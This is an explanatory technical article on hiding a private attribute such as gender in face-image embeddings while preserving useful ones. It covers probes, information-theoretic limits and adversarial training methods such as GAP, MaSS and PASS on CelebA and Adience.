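# Suppressing a private attribute in face-image embeddings while keeping useful ones: methods and measurement

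## What a face embedding reveals and what suppression tries to hide

A face embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a photo of a face. Software uses the list in place of the photo, for instance to check whether two photos show the same person or to train a classifier for a new task. The list also contains information unnecessary for those tasks, and whoever holds it can usually tell whether the photo shows a man or a woman, even when nobody trained the network for that. Attribute suppression changes the data before release so that one such trait, the private attribute, can't be predicted from it, while chosen useful attributes, such as whether the person is smiling, still can.

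### From photograph to embedding

FaceNet, a face-recognition network from Google, is a good place to see where the numbers come from. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a convolutional network to map each photo x to a vector f(x) of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. Training runs on triplets: an anchor photo a, a second photo p of the same person, and a photo n of somebody else. For every triplet the network should satisfy

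‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

In each triplet, the two photos of one person should lie closer together than the photos of two different people, by at least a margin α, set to 0.2. The loss is the amount by which a triplet misses this condition, or zero if the triplet meets it. Training used 100 to 200 million face crops of about 8 million people. The trained system uses distance to measure likeness and declares a match when the squared distance between two vectors falls below a threshold. Each face takes up 128 bytes.

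OpenAI trained CLIP, a general image model, on 400 million pairs of images and texts, without any face-matching goal. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) describes a loss that pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of texts that belong to other images.

A face-recognition system keeps one embedding, or template, for every enrolled person and compares new photos with it. Operators rarely retrain the network because retraining changes every embedding, so everyone would have to enrol again, as Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues point out in *TEMPER* (2026). Much work on suppression therefore starts from existing embeddings.

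*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies chest X-rays as well as faces, reports that medical centres increasingly exchange embeddings instead of images because embeddings are easier to store and send, and the recipient only has to train a small model on top. Mosallanezhad, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Privacy and Utility Preserving Image Representation*, add a privacy argument. They cite the 2019 cyberattack on a subcontractor of US Customs and Border Protection that exposed travellers' photos, and propose releasing a protected vector in place of the picture. The vector needs protection, they warn, because a well-trained classifier could still predict gender from an ordinary learned one.

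Öztürk and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, one considered especially sensitive. A thief who has only the templates can try to infer it.

### What a probe can read

To find out whether an embedding contains information about a trait, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the trait from the embedding. If the probe works on people who were not in its training data, the embedding contains that information.

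In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained one network to predict many attributes at once from finished embeddings. They used two face datasets with 113 attribute labels between them and kept the people in the training and test sets separate. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that guessing scores 50% however uneven the classes are. They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all test photos, and predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half of the predictions in which the network was most confident. Thirty-nine attributes met the first standard and another 35 met only the second, so nearly half of the reported 74 predictable attributes depend on the more forgiving test.

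For FaceNet embeddings of CelebA photos (a celebrity dataset, described below), balanced accuracy was 98.9% for "Male", 85.5% for "Young" and 80.1% for "Smiling". ArcFace, a later recognition network with 512-number embeddings, gave 98.4%, 83.6% and 71.7%. Gender is by far the easiest of the three attributes to predict, which makes it harder to hide gender in a recognition embedding while keeping the smile.

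Gender stays fixed across photos of one person and differs between many pairs of people, so encoding it helps a network meet the triplet condition. It is less clear why embeddings encode smiling, which a recognition network should ignore. Terhörst and colleagues found that hairstyles, beards and glasses come through strongly as well. The triplet loss is probably part of the reason. Schroff and colleagues chose it partly because it does not force all photos of one person onto a single point, which leaves room for embeddings to vary with expression and hair. CLIP's encoding of gender is easier to explain, because people often mention men and women in captions.

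Other networks and datasets give much the same picture for gender:

- *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, put a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings and classified gender correctly for 96.5% of the faces labelled White in the FairFace dataset and 97.7% of the rest.
- Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, read gender from unprotected ArcFace embeddings with 98.12% accuracy, and ethnicity with 98.81%. Their dataset, CelebSet, has only 80 people in it, which leaves room for a classifier that recognises the person and not the trait.
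- Öztürk and colleagues trained their probes on one face dataset and tested them on different people in another. A neural network with four hidden layers still read gender from ArcFace embeddings with 95.8% balanced accuracy.

The last of these experiments also tried a logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary between the classes, on the same untouched embeddings. It reached 65.1%. With only this simple probe, the researchers would have concluded that the embeddings contain fairly little information about gender. Terhörst and colleagues point out that a successful classifier shows that the information is present, while a failed one may just have been too weak or have had too little data. This uncertainty applies to every claim of successful suppression, because each one rests on a failed classifier.

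### Protector, recipient, attacker

He and colleagues separate three parties, and their scheme carries over to faces with little change. They call the protector the "custodian".

| Party | What it holds | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | The original photos, their private and useful labels, and the embedding network | To release data that supports the useful attributes and gives away as little as possible about the private one |
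| Honest recipient | The released data, with useful labels for the training samples | To train a classifier for a useful attribute |
| Attacker | The released data, with private labels for some of it | To infer the private attribute for everybody else |

The attacker can be a curious recipient of the embeddings. In the medical example of He and colleagues, a participating hospital knows from its own records which of its patients had a chest tube, trains a classifier on those patients' released embeddings, and applies it to the patients of other hospitals. It can do this without knowing how the protector's transformation works. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the attacker more access. It has the protector's training data and can run any photo through the transformation, so it can produce labelled examples at will. Kaushik and colleagues consider a cloud service to which a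 user submits a face or an embedding for recognition, so the honest recipient and the attacker may be the same company.

All of these attackers can train a new classifier after the protector has finished, so a transformation that only confuses classifiers trained on unaltered photos would not stop any of them.

### The task and the dataset

Chen and colleagues give a concrete example of the problem, which is to hide the attribute "Male" while keeping "Smiling" and "Young". They release face images rather than embeddings, but the same three labels can be used to score either.

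The labels come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced the more than eight million annotations. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports that the dataset has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each image with 40 true/false attributes, and calls it the most-used research dataset in its area. The creators disclosed only that a "professional labeling company" did the labelling. "Male" is thus a labeller's yes-or-no judgement about a photo, and some of the labels are wrong.

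Accuracy on such labels means little without a baseline. An attacker who ignores the data altogether and always gives the commoner answer will be right quite often. Chen and colleagues report that baseline for each label, next to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original images:

| Label | Always guessing the commoner answer | Classifier on original images |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 59.4% | 98.9% |
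| Smiling | 50.8% | 92.9% |
| Young | 75.2% | 87.9% |

Perfect suppression of "Male" would reduce the attacker's accuracy to 59.4%, not to 50% or zero. Accuracy on "Young" needs the most careful interpretation because three quarters of the faces share the same label. Using the photo can therefore improve accuracy by at most 12.7 percentage points over always guessing that label. A method that leaves "Young" at 81.6% has lost half of that improvement, although 81.6% looks respectable on its own.

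### An early attempt with image filters

Selective suppression of attributes is older than today's embeddings. Whitehill and Movellan (2011), in *Discriminately Decreasing Discriminability with Learned Image Filters*, wanted to send face photos to crowdworkers for labelling without revealing more than the task required. They knew of no earlier work that learned filters to preserve one attribute and suppress another.

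Their photos were tiny, 16×16 pixels, and the filter was a mask that multiplies each pixel by a learned weight. To choose the weights they used Fisher's measure of how separable two classes are, the ratio of the variance between the classes to the variance within them, taken along whichever direction makes it largest. Write J for that number. The algorithm adjusts the mask θ by gradient descent to make

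log(J for gender / J for smiling) + β‖θ‖²

as small as possible, where the last term keeps the weights from growing. They fitted the mask on 1,740 frontal faces, half of them male and half smiling.

The researchers recognized that many of the learned filters are invertible, so a plain linear regression could recover the original image exactly from the filtered one. A further step hides the private attribute: a deliberately constrained regression reconstructs a face-like image from the filtered pixels and clearly restores only the features that the filter left prominent. The researchers chose the strength of the constraint by eye, adjusting it until the smile was visible in training images and the gender was not.

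Ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked at pairs of filtered faces and judged which was smiling more, or which was male, and the majority vote was taken as the answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the filter built to hide gender and keep the smile, accuracy on gender fell from 98% to 58%, while accuracy on smiles went from 94% to 96%. Showing only the mouth, the obvious manual alternative, also gave 96% on smiles but left gender at 74%. The opposite filter, built to keep gender and hide the smile, did less well. Accuracy on smiles fell to 64%, but accuracy on gender also dropped, from 98% to 86%.

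Whitehill and Movellan also tested whether people could still recognise the filtered faces. Workers answered 40 questions, each asking them to match a face to one of ten unfiltered candidates. Half the questions used filtered faces. Every worker matched all the unfiltered faces correctly. On filtered faces, the majority vote was right 15% of the time and the best single worker 30%, compared with 10% for guessing. The filter was not designed to hide identity, but Whitehill and Movellan suggest that gender may be one of the main dimensions along which faces differ, so removing it also removes much of the identity.

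These striking results came from human attackers looking at blurry thumbnails. The study did not train a new classifier on the filtered images to recover the suppressed gender, which the attackers described above would do first.

### Neighbouring aims

Hiding identity is a different goal from hiding an attribute. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) notes that systems that disguise who a person is often keep age and gender visible on purpose. *TrustCLIP* (2026) transforms CLIP features so that it is hard to rebuild a face from them. A face detector found a face in 70.2% of the pictures reconstructed from plain CLIP features, but in only 19.8% of those reconstructed from the protected ones. A probe for hair colour still scored 89.9% on the protected features, compared with 91.4% on the plain ones.

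Fairness research uses much of the same mathematics as attribute suppression, but it derives its training losses from fairness metrics, as Chen and colleagues explain, rather than from what an attacker could learn. A hiring model may treat men and women alike while its embeddings still reveal whether an applicant is a man or a woman.

Differential privacy requires a randomised procedure to give nearly the same distribution of outputs for any two datasets that differ in one record, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular person's data was included. It does not target any one trait. When Chen and colleagues ran four differential privacy methods on CelebA, a classifier trained on the output still predicted the "Male" attribute with 90.8% to 98.0% accuracy. Adding more noise hides gender, but it also hides everything else. When Kaushik and colleagues added enough noise to ArcFace embeddings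 to reduce gender accuracy from 98.12% to 49.49%, identification accuracy for the 80 people in their dataset fell from 99.42% to 1.28%, which is about chance.

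## The objective, and the limit that correlated attributes set

To hide gender while preserving other attributes, a method needs an objective that penalises information about gender in the released data and rewards information about the rest. PASS and related methods measure both using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information also gives a limit on how much information about a useful attribute can be kept, which depends on the correlation between the useful and private attributes.

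### Entropy and mutual information

Take an invented population of 1,000 faces. The private attribute S is gender and the useful attribute U is smiling.

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Women | 330 | 270 | 600 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone has seen any data. If p(u) is the share of faces with value u, then

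H(U) = −Σ p(u) ln p(u)

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or one bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of zero. Since 49% of the faces smile, H(U) is very close to a fair coin's entropy, at 0.693 nats.

Conditional entropy, H(U|S), is the uncertainty about the smile that remains on average once gender is known. Among the men 40% smile, which gives 0.673 nats, and among the women 55% smile, which gives 0.688. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.682 nats. Mutual information is the difference:

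I(U;S) = H(U) − H(U|S) ≈ 0.011 nats

Mutual information is symmetric, so smiling provides as much information about gender as gender does about smiling. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, explain why I(X′;S) is a sensible measure of an attacker's success. Suppose the attacker assigns a probability to each possible value of S, and its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the true one. Before the release, it does best by stating the population shares, which gives an average loss of H(S). Seeing the released data X′ lowers its average loss to H(S|X′), a reduction of exactly I(X′;S).

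An attacker may instead want to minimize another loss, such as the number of wrong guesses. For any loss function whose absolute value never exceeds L, Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that seeing X′ reduces the attacker's expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(X′;S). This bound is loose. If each wrong guess counts as a loss of 1, the bound still allows accuracy to improve by up to 30 percentage points at a leakage of 0.011 nats. Guaranteeing an improvement of less than one point would require a leakage below about 0.00001 nats.

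### Two ways to write the objective

Makhdoumi and colleagues called their version of the problem the privacy funnel. The protector looks for a rule, usually a random one, that turns the original data X into a release X′ and solves

minimise I(X′;S) subject to I(X′;X) ≥ R

The release should reveal as little as possible about the private attribute S while retaining at least R nats of information about the original data X. The older information bottleneck does the opposite, compressing X as far as possible while retaining a set amount of information about S.

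The privacy funnel is not a convex problem, so a search can settle on a solution that is only locally best. The algorithm in the 2014 paper starts by releasing X unchanged, then repeatedly merges the pair of output values that reduces leakage most. It stops when another merge would break the requirement. This is practical for census records with a modest number of possible values. There are too many possible face photos to list, so the later methods train neural networks instead.

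Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024), in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, apply the idea to embeddings already produced by face-recognition networks such as ArcFace. They maximise I(X′;X) under a cap on leakage, and also give a weighted version, I(X′;X) − α I(X′;S), in which a larger α penalises leakage more heavily. In both versions, all the information in X counts as useful.

PASS, the method of Chen and colleagues that replaces each photo with another one, adds a separate reward for the attributes that somebody has labelled as useful. With one attribute of each kind, its objective is

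minimise I(X′;S) − λ I(X′;U) − μ I(X′;X)

The first term is leakage. The second rewards information about the useful attribute and is weighted by λ, so at λ = 2, one more nat of information about the smile offsets up to two more nats of leakage. The third term rewards information about the whole photo and is meant to preserve unlabelled traits. It conflicts with the first term because the photo also contains information about gender. With several attributes, the first two terms become sums.

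The default weights are λ = N/M and μ = 0.2N. In the objective, M is the number of private attributes and N is the number of useful ones. Hiding "Male" while keeping "Smiling" and "Young" therefore gives λ = 2 and μ = 0.4. But the paper swaps the two letters when it defines its overall score, and with that definition the weights would be 0.5 and 0.2.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers uses limits instead of weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MaSS*, write the problem as

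maximise I(X′;F) subject to I(X′;S) ≤ m and I(X′;U) ≥ n

Here m is the most leakage the protector will tolerate and n is the least information about the useful attribute it will accept, both in nats. F stands for features that a network learns to extract from the photo, which substitute for useful traits that have no labels. This form lets the protector set a limit on leakage directly, whereas weights determine it only indirectly, through the trade-off. However, the protector may choose values of m and n that no release can satisfy.

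Neither method can compute these quantities exactly for photos. MaSS estimates them with classifiers that it trains alongside the transformation, and PASS minimises an upper bound on its objective.

### The ceiling

Some combinations of m and n are impossible because the attributes are correlated. The MaSS paper gives the example of age and hair colour. Older people more often have grey or white hair, so a release that hides age has to give up some information about hair colour. For any release X′ made from the photo,

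I(X′;U) ≤ I(X′;S) + H(U|S)

The proof takes one line:

I(X′;U) ≤ I(X′;U,S) = I(X′;S) + I(X′;U|S) ≤ I(X′;S) + H(U|S)

The first step holds because a release reveals at least as much about two attributes together as about either one alone. The equality splits the joint information into what the release reveals about gender and what it adds about the smile once the gender is known. The second part can't exceed H(U|S), the uncertainty about the smile that remains when only the gender is known.

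Chen and colleagues assume that the photo fully determines both attributes. If it does not, I(X;U|S) replaces H(U|S) and the ceiling is lower. This matters for CelebA because some of its labels are wrong, and no method could read them from the photo.

The PASS paper extends the result to several useful attributes:

Σ I(X′;Uⱼ) ≤ I(X′;S) + H(U₁,…,U_N|S) + C(U₁,…,U_N)

The extra term C, called total correlation, is the sum of the useful attributes' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is needed because the left side counts information shared by two useful attributes twice, as it would for "Smiling" and an open mouth. At zero leakage, the right side equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the information that the useful attributes jointly carry about gender. The total loss across the attributes is therefore at least as large as the information they jointly carry about gender.

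These limits depend only on the labels, so both papers calculate them before any training. For the 1,000 faces, an embedding that leaks nothing about gender can keep at most 0.682 of the 0.693 nats of information about smiling, a loss of at least 0.011 nats, or 1.6%.

### What zero leakage costs

It would be easy to read that 1.6% as the price of perfect suppression. The inequality only says that the price can't be lower, and here it is much higher. Rassouli and Gündüz (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy*, worked out the exact optimum for a private attribute with two values. When the useful attribute has two values as well, the most that a release with zero leakage can retain is

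H(U) − |β| · H(S)

where β is the difference between the two groups' rates of the useful attribute, in the notation of He and colleagues. In the example β is 15 percentage points and H(S) is 0.673 nats, so the unavoidable loss is 0.101 nats, about 15% of the information about smiling.

A release that achieves this optimum needs only three codes:

| Code | Men | Women | What the recipient learns |
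|---|---|---|---|
| A (400 faces) | 160 smiling | 240 smiling | Smiling |
| B (450 faces) | 180 not smiling | 270 not smiling | Not smiling |
| C (150 faces) | 60 not smiling | 90 smiling | Smiling, with 60% probability |

Men make up 40% of the faces in every code, as they do in the population, so an attacker learns nothing about gender from the code. The protector fills A and B with as many faces as it can while keeping that proportion. The remaining faces, non-smiling men and smiling women, have to share code C, where all the information loss occurs.

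A recipient who guesses "smiling" for code C correctly classifies 940 of the 1,000 faces. No other release with zero leakage allows better accuracy. If the release is independent of gender, the recipient must answer "smiling" at the same rate for men and women. Since 40% of the men and 55% of the women are smiling, any common rate produces at least 60 errors.

The gap of about 0.09 nats between the ceiling and the optimum comes from a term that the proof drops. This term, which He and colleagues call conditional leakage, is the information the release gives about gender to someone who already knows whether the person is smiling. For example, anyone who knows that a face in code C is smiling also knows that it belongs to a woman.

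To assign these codes, the protector must use the person's gender as well as the smile. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, studied a protector who sees only the useful attribute. If the useful and private attributes each have two values and are at all correlated, this protector can't release anything useful without some leakage. A useful release with zero leakage can be possible when the useful attribute has more values. In one of their examples, the useful attribute has four values and an entropy of 1.75 bits. The ceiling is about 1.6 bits, and the best release with zero leakage retains about 0.9 bits.

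Perfect privacy loses a lot of useful information here, but allowing a very small amount of leakage avoids that loss entirely. If the protector publishes the smile label, the recipient gets all 0.693 nats and the attacker gets 0.011. This reaches the ceiling exactly. Men are 33% of the smiling faces and 47% of the others, so the attacker should still guess "woman" every time, and its accuracy stays at 60%.

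This makes the two objectives behave differently. Leaving aside the reward for the whole photo, the weighted objective ranks the published label above the three codes whenever λ is above about 0.11. Both readings of PASS's default are far above that, so the objective would rank a little leakage above none. MaSS normally sets m to zero and n to the highest value the ceiling allows, which would be 0.682 nats in this example. No release can meet both limits, because zero leakage permits at most 0.592 nats. The same problem arises for any two-valued attributes that are correlated but don't determine each other. Training still runs, since MaSS turns the limits into penalties, but the result has to miss at least one of them.

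### "Male" and "Young" in CelebA

The same calculation works for real labels. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, lists 84,434 CelebA images labelled "Male" and 156,734 labelled "Young", and reports that 63.3% of the "Male" images are also "Young". CelebA has 202,599 images in total, so about 87.4% of the images not labelled "Male" are "Young". The table compares these labels with the invented population.

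| | Smiling, 1,000 invented faces | "Young", CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the useful attribute | 0.693 nats | 0.535 nats |
| Difference between men and women | 15 points | 24 points |
| Loss at zero leakage according to the ceiling | at least 0.011 nats (1.6%) | at least 0.040 nats (7.5%) |
| Smallest possible loss at zero leakage | 0.101 nats (15%) | 0.164 nats (31%) |
| Best accuracy on the useful attribute at zero leakage | 94% | 90% |
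| Accuracy from always guessing the commoner answer | 51% | 77% |
| Attacker's accuracy on gender, given the exact useful label | 60% | 66% |
| Attacker's accuracy on gender, given nothing | 60% | 58% |

Age is a harder case than the invented smile example. Completely hiding "Male" removes nearly a third of the information about "Young", and publishing the exact "Young" label improves the attacker's accuracy at guessing "Male" by 8 percentage points. Any release from which a recipient can read "Young" perfectly gives the attacker at least this advantage. These figures also assume that the protector knows every label. A protector would do worse if they had to judge age from photos, where Chen and colleagues' classifier reached 87.9%.

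### Which losses are unavoidable

An embedding can lose information about a useful attribute because that attribute is correlated with gender or because the method removes more than it needs to. The calculation above helps distinguish these causes, although it considers one useful attribute at a time and a real release has to preserve several.

In Rassouli and Gündüz's construction, each code in an optimal release with zero leakage stands for one possible answer for a man and one for a woman. If the recipient wants the whole photo, each code can stand for one man's photo and one woman's photo. The loss is exactly H(S), about 0.68 nats for CelebA, so the release reaches the ceiling for whole photos. The recipient can recover a trait whenever both photos in a pair share it. A pairing that matches smiles perfectly may match ages badly, so the best result for each attribute separately may not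 be possible for all of them together.

Chen and colleagues tested PASS on CelebA with "Male" as the private attribute. They report how much of a classifier's advantage over guessing survived:

| Attribute | Labels used in training? | Advantage over guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Male (private) | Yes | 4.9% |
| Smiling | Yes | 98.3% |
| Young | Yes | 78.6% |
| High cheekbones | No | 86.7% |
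| Mouth slightly open | No | 67.0% |
| Attractive | No | 58.1% |

Correlation with gender probably doesn't explain the loss on open mouths. If half of all faces have an open mouth and a classifier can detect it almost perfectly, losing a third of the advantage over chance means losing about 16 percentage points of accuracy. For correlation alone to force that loss, the rates for men and women would have to differ by about 40 points, which seems implausible. Smiles and open mouths also tend to occur together, so a release that keeps nearly all the information about smiling should be able to keep more about mouths. The loss more likely occurred because PASS wasn't trained on the mouth labels.

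"Attractive" is less clear, because labellers may well have applied the word to women much more often than to men, which would make part of the loss unavoidable. "Young" lost about a fifth of its advantage, and its 24-point difference between men and women is large enough to explain that loss. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 31% in the earlier table, because they measure accuracy rather than nats and because PASS leaked a little information about gender.

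Identity is the extreme case, because it determines gender. Anyone who can name the person can look up the gender, so the best attack on gender is at least as accurate as identification. In one MaSS experiment, Chen and colleagues hid gender in phone motion data from 24 people while trying to preserve identity. A classifier identified the person from the transformed data with 59.3% accuracy, down from 90.3% on the original data. The classifier attacking gender reached 58.7%, compared with 57.0% for guessing. An attacker who used the identity classifier and looked up each person's gender would have done better than the reported attack, even without counting the times the classifier named the wrong person but the right gender.

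## Training against an adversary, and what a retrained attacker recovers

Measuring how much a transformed photo reveals about gender requires the true probability of "Male" for every picture the transformation could produce. That probability is unknown, so many methods train a classifier to estimate it. In adversarial training, one network transforms the data while a second, the adversary, tries to predict the private attribute from the result. The two train against each other, ideally until the adversary does no better than guessing. In several experiments, a new classifier trained after the transformation was finished could recover much of what the adversary missed.

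### One training step

Generative adversarial privacy, or GAP, is a simple early version. Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*, give a training loop that builds on it. The transformation f is a neural network that takes a photo x and some random noise z and returns an altered photo x′ = f(x, z). The adversary is an image classifier. If smiling is the private attribute, one training step goes like this:

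1. The program draws a batch of photos with their smile labels and transforms each photo.
2. The adversary gives each transformed photo a probability of smiling.
3. The adversary's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the true label, averaged over the batch. The program adjusts the adversary's weights slightly to lower this loss.
4. The program adjusts the transformation's weights slightly to raise the same loss.

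Suppose the adversary gives a smiling face a 90% probability of smiling, for a loss of about 0.11. Step 3 pushes that probability towards 100%. In step 4, the program traces the loss back through the adversary to the pixels to find which changes to the picture would mislead the adversary most, then alters the transformation to produce more of them. The loop repeats with another batch. Martinsson and colleagues update the transformation before the adversary, but the order should matter little over thousands of rounds.

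Some programs combine the last two steps by placing a gradient reversal layer between the transformation and the adversary. The layer passes data forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient passing backward, so a single pass trains the adversary to predict the attribute and the transformation to prevent it.

A blank picture would defeat any adversary, so something has to hold the transformation back. GAP limits the average distance between the original photos and the altered ones to a chosen value ε. Martinsson and colleagues enforce the limit by adding a penalty to the transformation's loss:

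λ · max(average distance − ε, 0)²

With λ set to 100,000, the penalty for exceeding the limit grows quickly. GAP uses no labels for useful attributes and relies on this limit alone to preserve them.

### Making the adversary wrong or unsure

In the PASS paper, Chen and colleagues sort earlier methods by what they try to do to the adversary. GAP and the video method PPDAR try to stop it from predicting correctly. ALR, which can hide attributes in images, and the video method BDQ try to make its predictions uncertain.

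When an attribute has only two values, zero adversary accuracy does not mean the attribute is private. If a transformation makes the adversary call every man a woman and every woman a man, anyone who notices can reverse the answers and be right every time, so the released data still fully reveals gender. Reversing the answers doesn't help if the adversary gives everyone the same probability of being a woman.

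A wrong prediction reveals less when the attribute has many possible values. An earlier method also called MaSS, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, hid the speaker's identity in recordings of 60 people. With the suppression loss and a penalty on large changes, the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0.0%, below the 1.7% expected from random guessing. A classifier that is never right still rules out one of the 60 speakers with each prediction. When the researchers added a term to preserve other information, accuracy was 1.7%. They describe making predictions random as a stronger condition than making them wrong, and their loss includes an entropy term that rewards uncertainty.

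In joint training the adversary keeps learning, so it would soon correct a consistent error. The transformation would then have to change again, and this cycle can continue without converging. A good score at the end of training may only mean that the adversary had not yet adapted to the transformation's latest change.

Martinsson and colleagues found a less obvious way to reverse a disguise. Their method removes the original smile and inserts a new one, or a neutral expression, according to a coin toss. Without the removal step, the inserting network could learn to edit a photo only when the coin toss differed from the original expression. The visible expression would then be independent of the real one, so a smile classifier could not recover it. But an attacker who could tell edited photos from untouched ones could recover every original expression, by reversing the expression in the edited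 photos and keeping it in the untouched ones. The researchers therefore remove the smile from every photo, so that every output is synthetic.

They also used StarGAN, an existing face-editing network, to change the private attribute at random. The results looked very convincing to people, but newly trained classifiers recovered the original attribute with 90% accuracy. Both their own method and GAP did better against such classifiers when they trained the transformation to maximise the adversary's uncertainty rather than its loss. This held on CelebA for hiding both smiles and gender.

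Entropy is highest when the adversary gives each answer a probability of 50%, but an adversary that has learned nothing from the embedding should predict the population shares. For "Male" in CelebA's test photos, these are 40.6% male and 59.4% not, and the entropy is only 0.018 nats below the maximum. For "Young", with a 75.2% majority, the difference is 0.13 nats, and a method that targets 50% pushes the adversary towards the wrong probabilities.

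The target can matter more for attributes with many values. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, hide identity while preserving CelebA's attribute labels. Their encoder splits each embedding into a part for release and a part that absorbs identity information and is discarded after training. They argue that training should concentrate on confusing the adversary about people who resemble each other, because telling them apart is not trivial. Their "focal entropy" targets equal probabilities among the 16 identities most similar to each face and, separately, among all the others. They describe splitting the probability evenly between the two groups, but their formula gives almost all of it to the similar identities.

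With ordinary entropy, a probe on the released part identified 6.1% of faces. With focal entropy it identified fewer than 1%, and accuracy on the useful attributes was 90% in both cases. This improvement has little relevance to gender, because a private attribute with only two values has no lookalike classes to single out, and with Klein and Nabi's settings focal entropy then reduces to ordinary entropy. When they tested on CelebA with gender as the sensitive attribute, they measured fairness in predicting smiles and did not report how well an attacker could recover gender.

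### How MaSS trains

The 2024 version of MaSS, which sets a limit m on leakage and a minimum n for useful information, is a good example of full adversarial training. Chen and colleagues train the transformation alongside one adversary for each private attribute and one cooperating classifier for each useful attribute. The adversaries and cooperating classifiers all start as classifiers that already work on the original data.

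The adversary's average loss gives an estimate of leakage, namely how far it falls below H(S), the loss from stating the population shares:

estimated I(X′;S) = H(S) − adversary's loss

The suppression penalty depends on how far this estimate exceeds m:

d = min(adversary's loss + m − H(S), 0)

penalty = d² + |d|

For the 1,000 invented faces from the previous section, H(S) is 0.673 nats. If m is zero and the adversary's loss is 0.400, the estimated leakage is 0.273 nats and the penalty is 0.348. The squared term penalizes large violations especially heavily, while the absolute term keeps the gradient from vanishing when the violation is small.

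The penalty disappears once the adversary's loss reaches 0.673, the loss from always predicting the population shares, so the transformation gains nothing by making the adversary do worse than that. The survey in Chen and colleagues' later PASS paper groups MaSS with methods that try to make the adversary wrong, but this cut-off makes MaSS less vulnerable to reversal than that grouping suggests.

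The preservation penalty mirrors the suppression penalty. For a useful attribute U,

d = max(cooperating classifier's loss + n − H(U), 0)

with the same penalty, d² + |d|. In the example H(U) is 0.693 nats and the ceiling allows n to be 0.682. If the cooperating classifier's loss is 0.100, the release appears to retain 0.593 nats about smiling, 0.089 short of the minimum, and the penalty is 0.097.

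Unlabelled features need a different approach, because no classifier can train on labels that don't exist. MaSS uses a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which works like a matching test. Take a batch of K + 1 photos. A network extracts a list of features from each original and from each transformed photo. The program then takes the features fⱼ of one original and scores every transformed photo in the batch by similarity:

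score(fⱼ, x′ᵢ) = exp(cos(fⱼ, h(x′ᵢ)) / τ)

Here h(x′ᵢ) is the feature list of transformed photo i, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and τ controls how sharply the score rises with similarity. The loss is

−ln [ score(fⱼ, x′ⱼ) / Σᵢ score(fⱼ, x′ᵢ) ]

The loss is close to zero when the correct transformed photo stands out clearly from the others, and ln(K + 1) when all of them look equally likely. Subtracting the loss from ln(K + 1) gives an estimate of how much information the transformed photo retains about the original features.

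This estimate cannot exceed ln(K + 1), which is 5.5 nats for a batch of 256. Once the transformed photos contain enough detail to tell the batch apart, preserving anything else barely lowers the loss. Background colour or hairstyle might supply much of that detail. The contrastive term therefore encourages the transformation to keep general information but does not ensure that any particular trait is preserved.

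MaSS also runs the test in the other direction, starting from a transformed photo and looking for its original. With L_F and L′_F for the two contrastive losses, the program minimises

(L_F + L′_F)/2 + λ · (sum of suppression and preservation penalties)

The penalties would enforce the limits strictly only if λ were infinite. Chen and colleagues set it to 1.

They tested the contrastive term on phone motion data, hiding gender and identity while treating the person's activity as an unlabelled useful attribute. They scored the results by Normalized Accuracy Gain (NAG), where 0% means no better than always giving the most common answer and 100% means as accurate as on the original data. The NAG for activity was 89.8% with the contrastive term, 81.6% with a penalty on the squared distance between original and transformed data in its place, and 72.8% with neither.

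### A perfect score on Adience

For faces, Chen and colleagues used Adience, a set of photos collected for research on recognising age and gender. They shrank the photos to 80×80 pixels, converted them to greyscale and kept only people with at least two photos, which left 1,042 identities. MaSS hid gender, and the researchers withheld the age and identity labels during training.

| Attribute | Accuracy from guessing | On original photos | After MaSS | NAG after MaSS |
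|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (private) | 52.4% | 97.7% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Age group | 28.9% | 93.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Identity | 2.8% | 93.8% | 72.6% | 76.6% |

GAP also reduced the gender score to 0%, but it scored lower on age (49.1%) and identity (56.2%). MSDA, a method for anonymising phone sensor data, preserved more of both but left gender at 31.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested the useful and private attributes differently. For age and identity, the useful attributes, they tuned a classifier on the final transformed photos. For gender, the private attribute, they used the adversary that MaSS had already learned to defeat during joint training.

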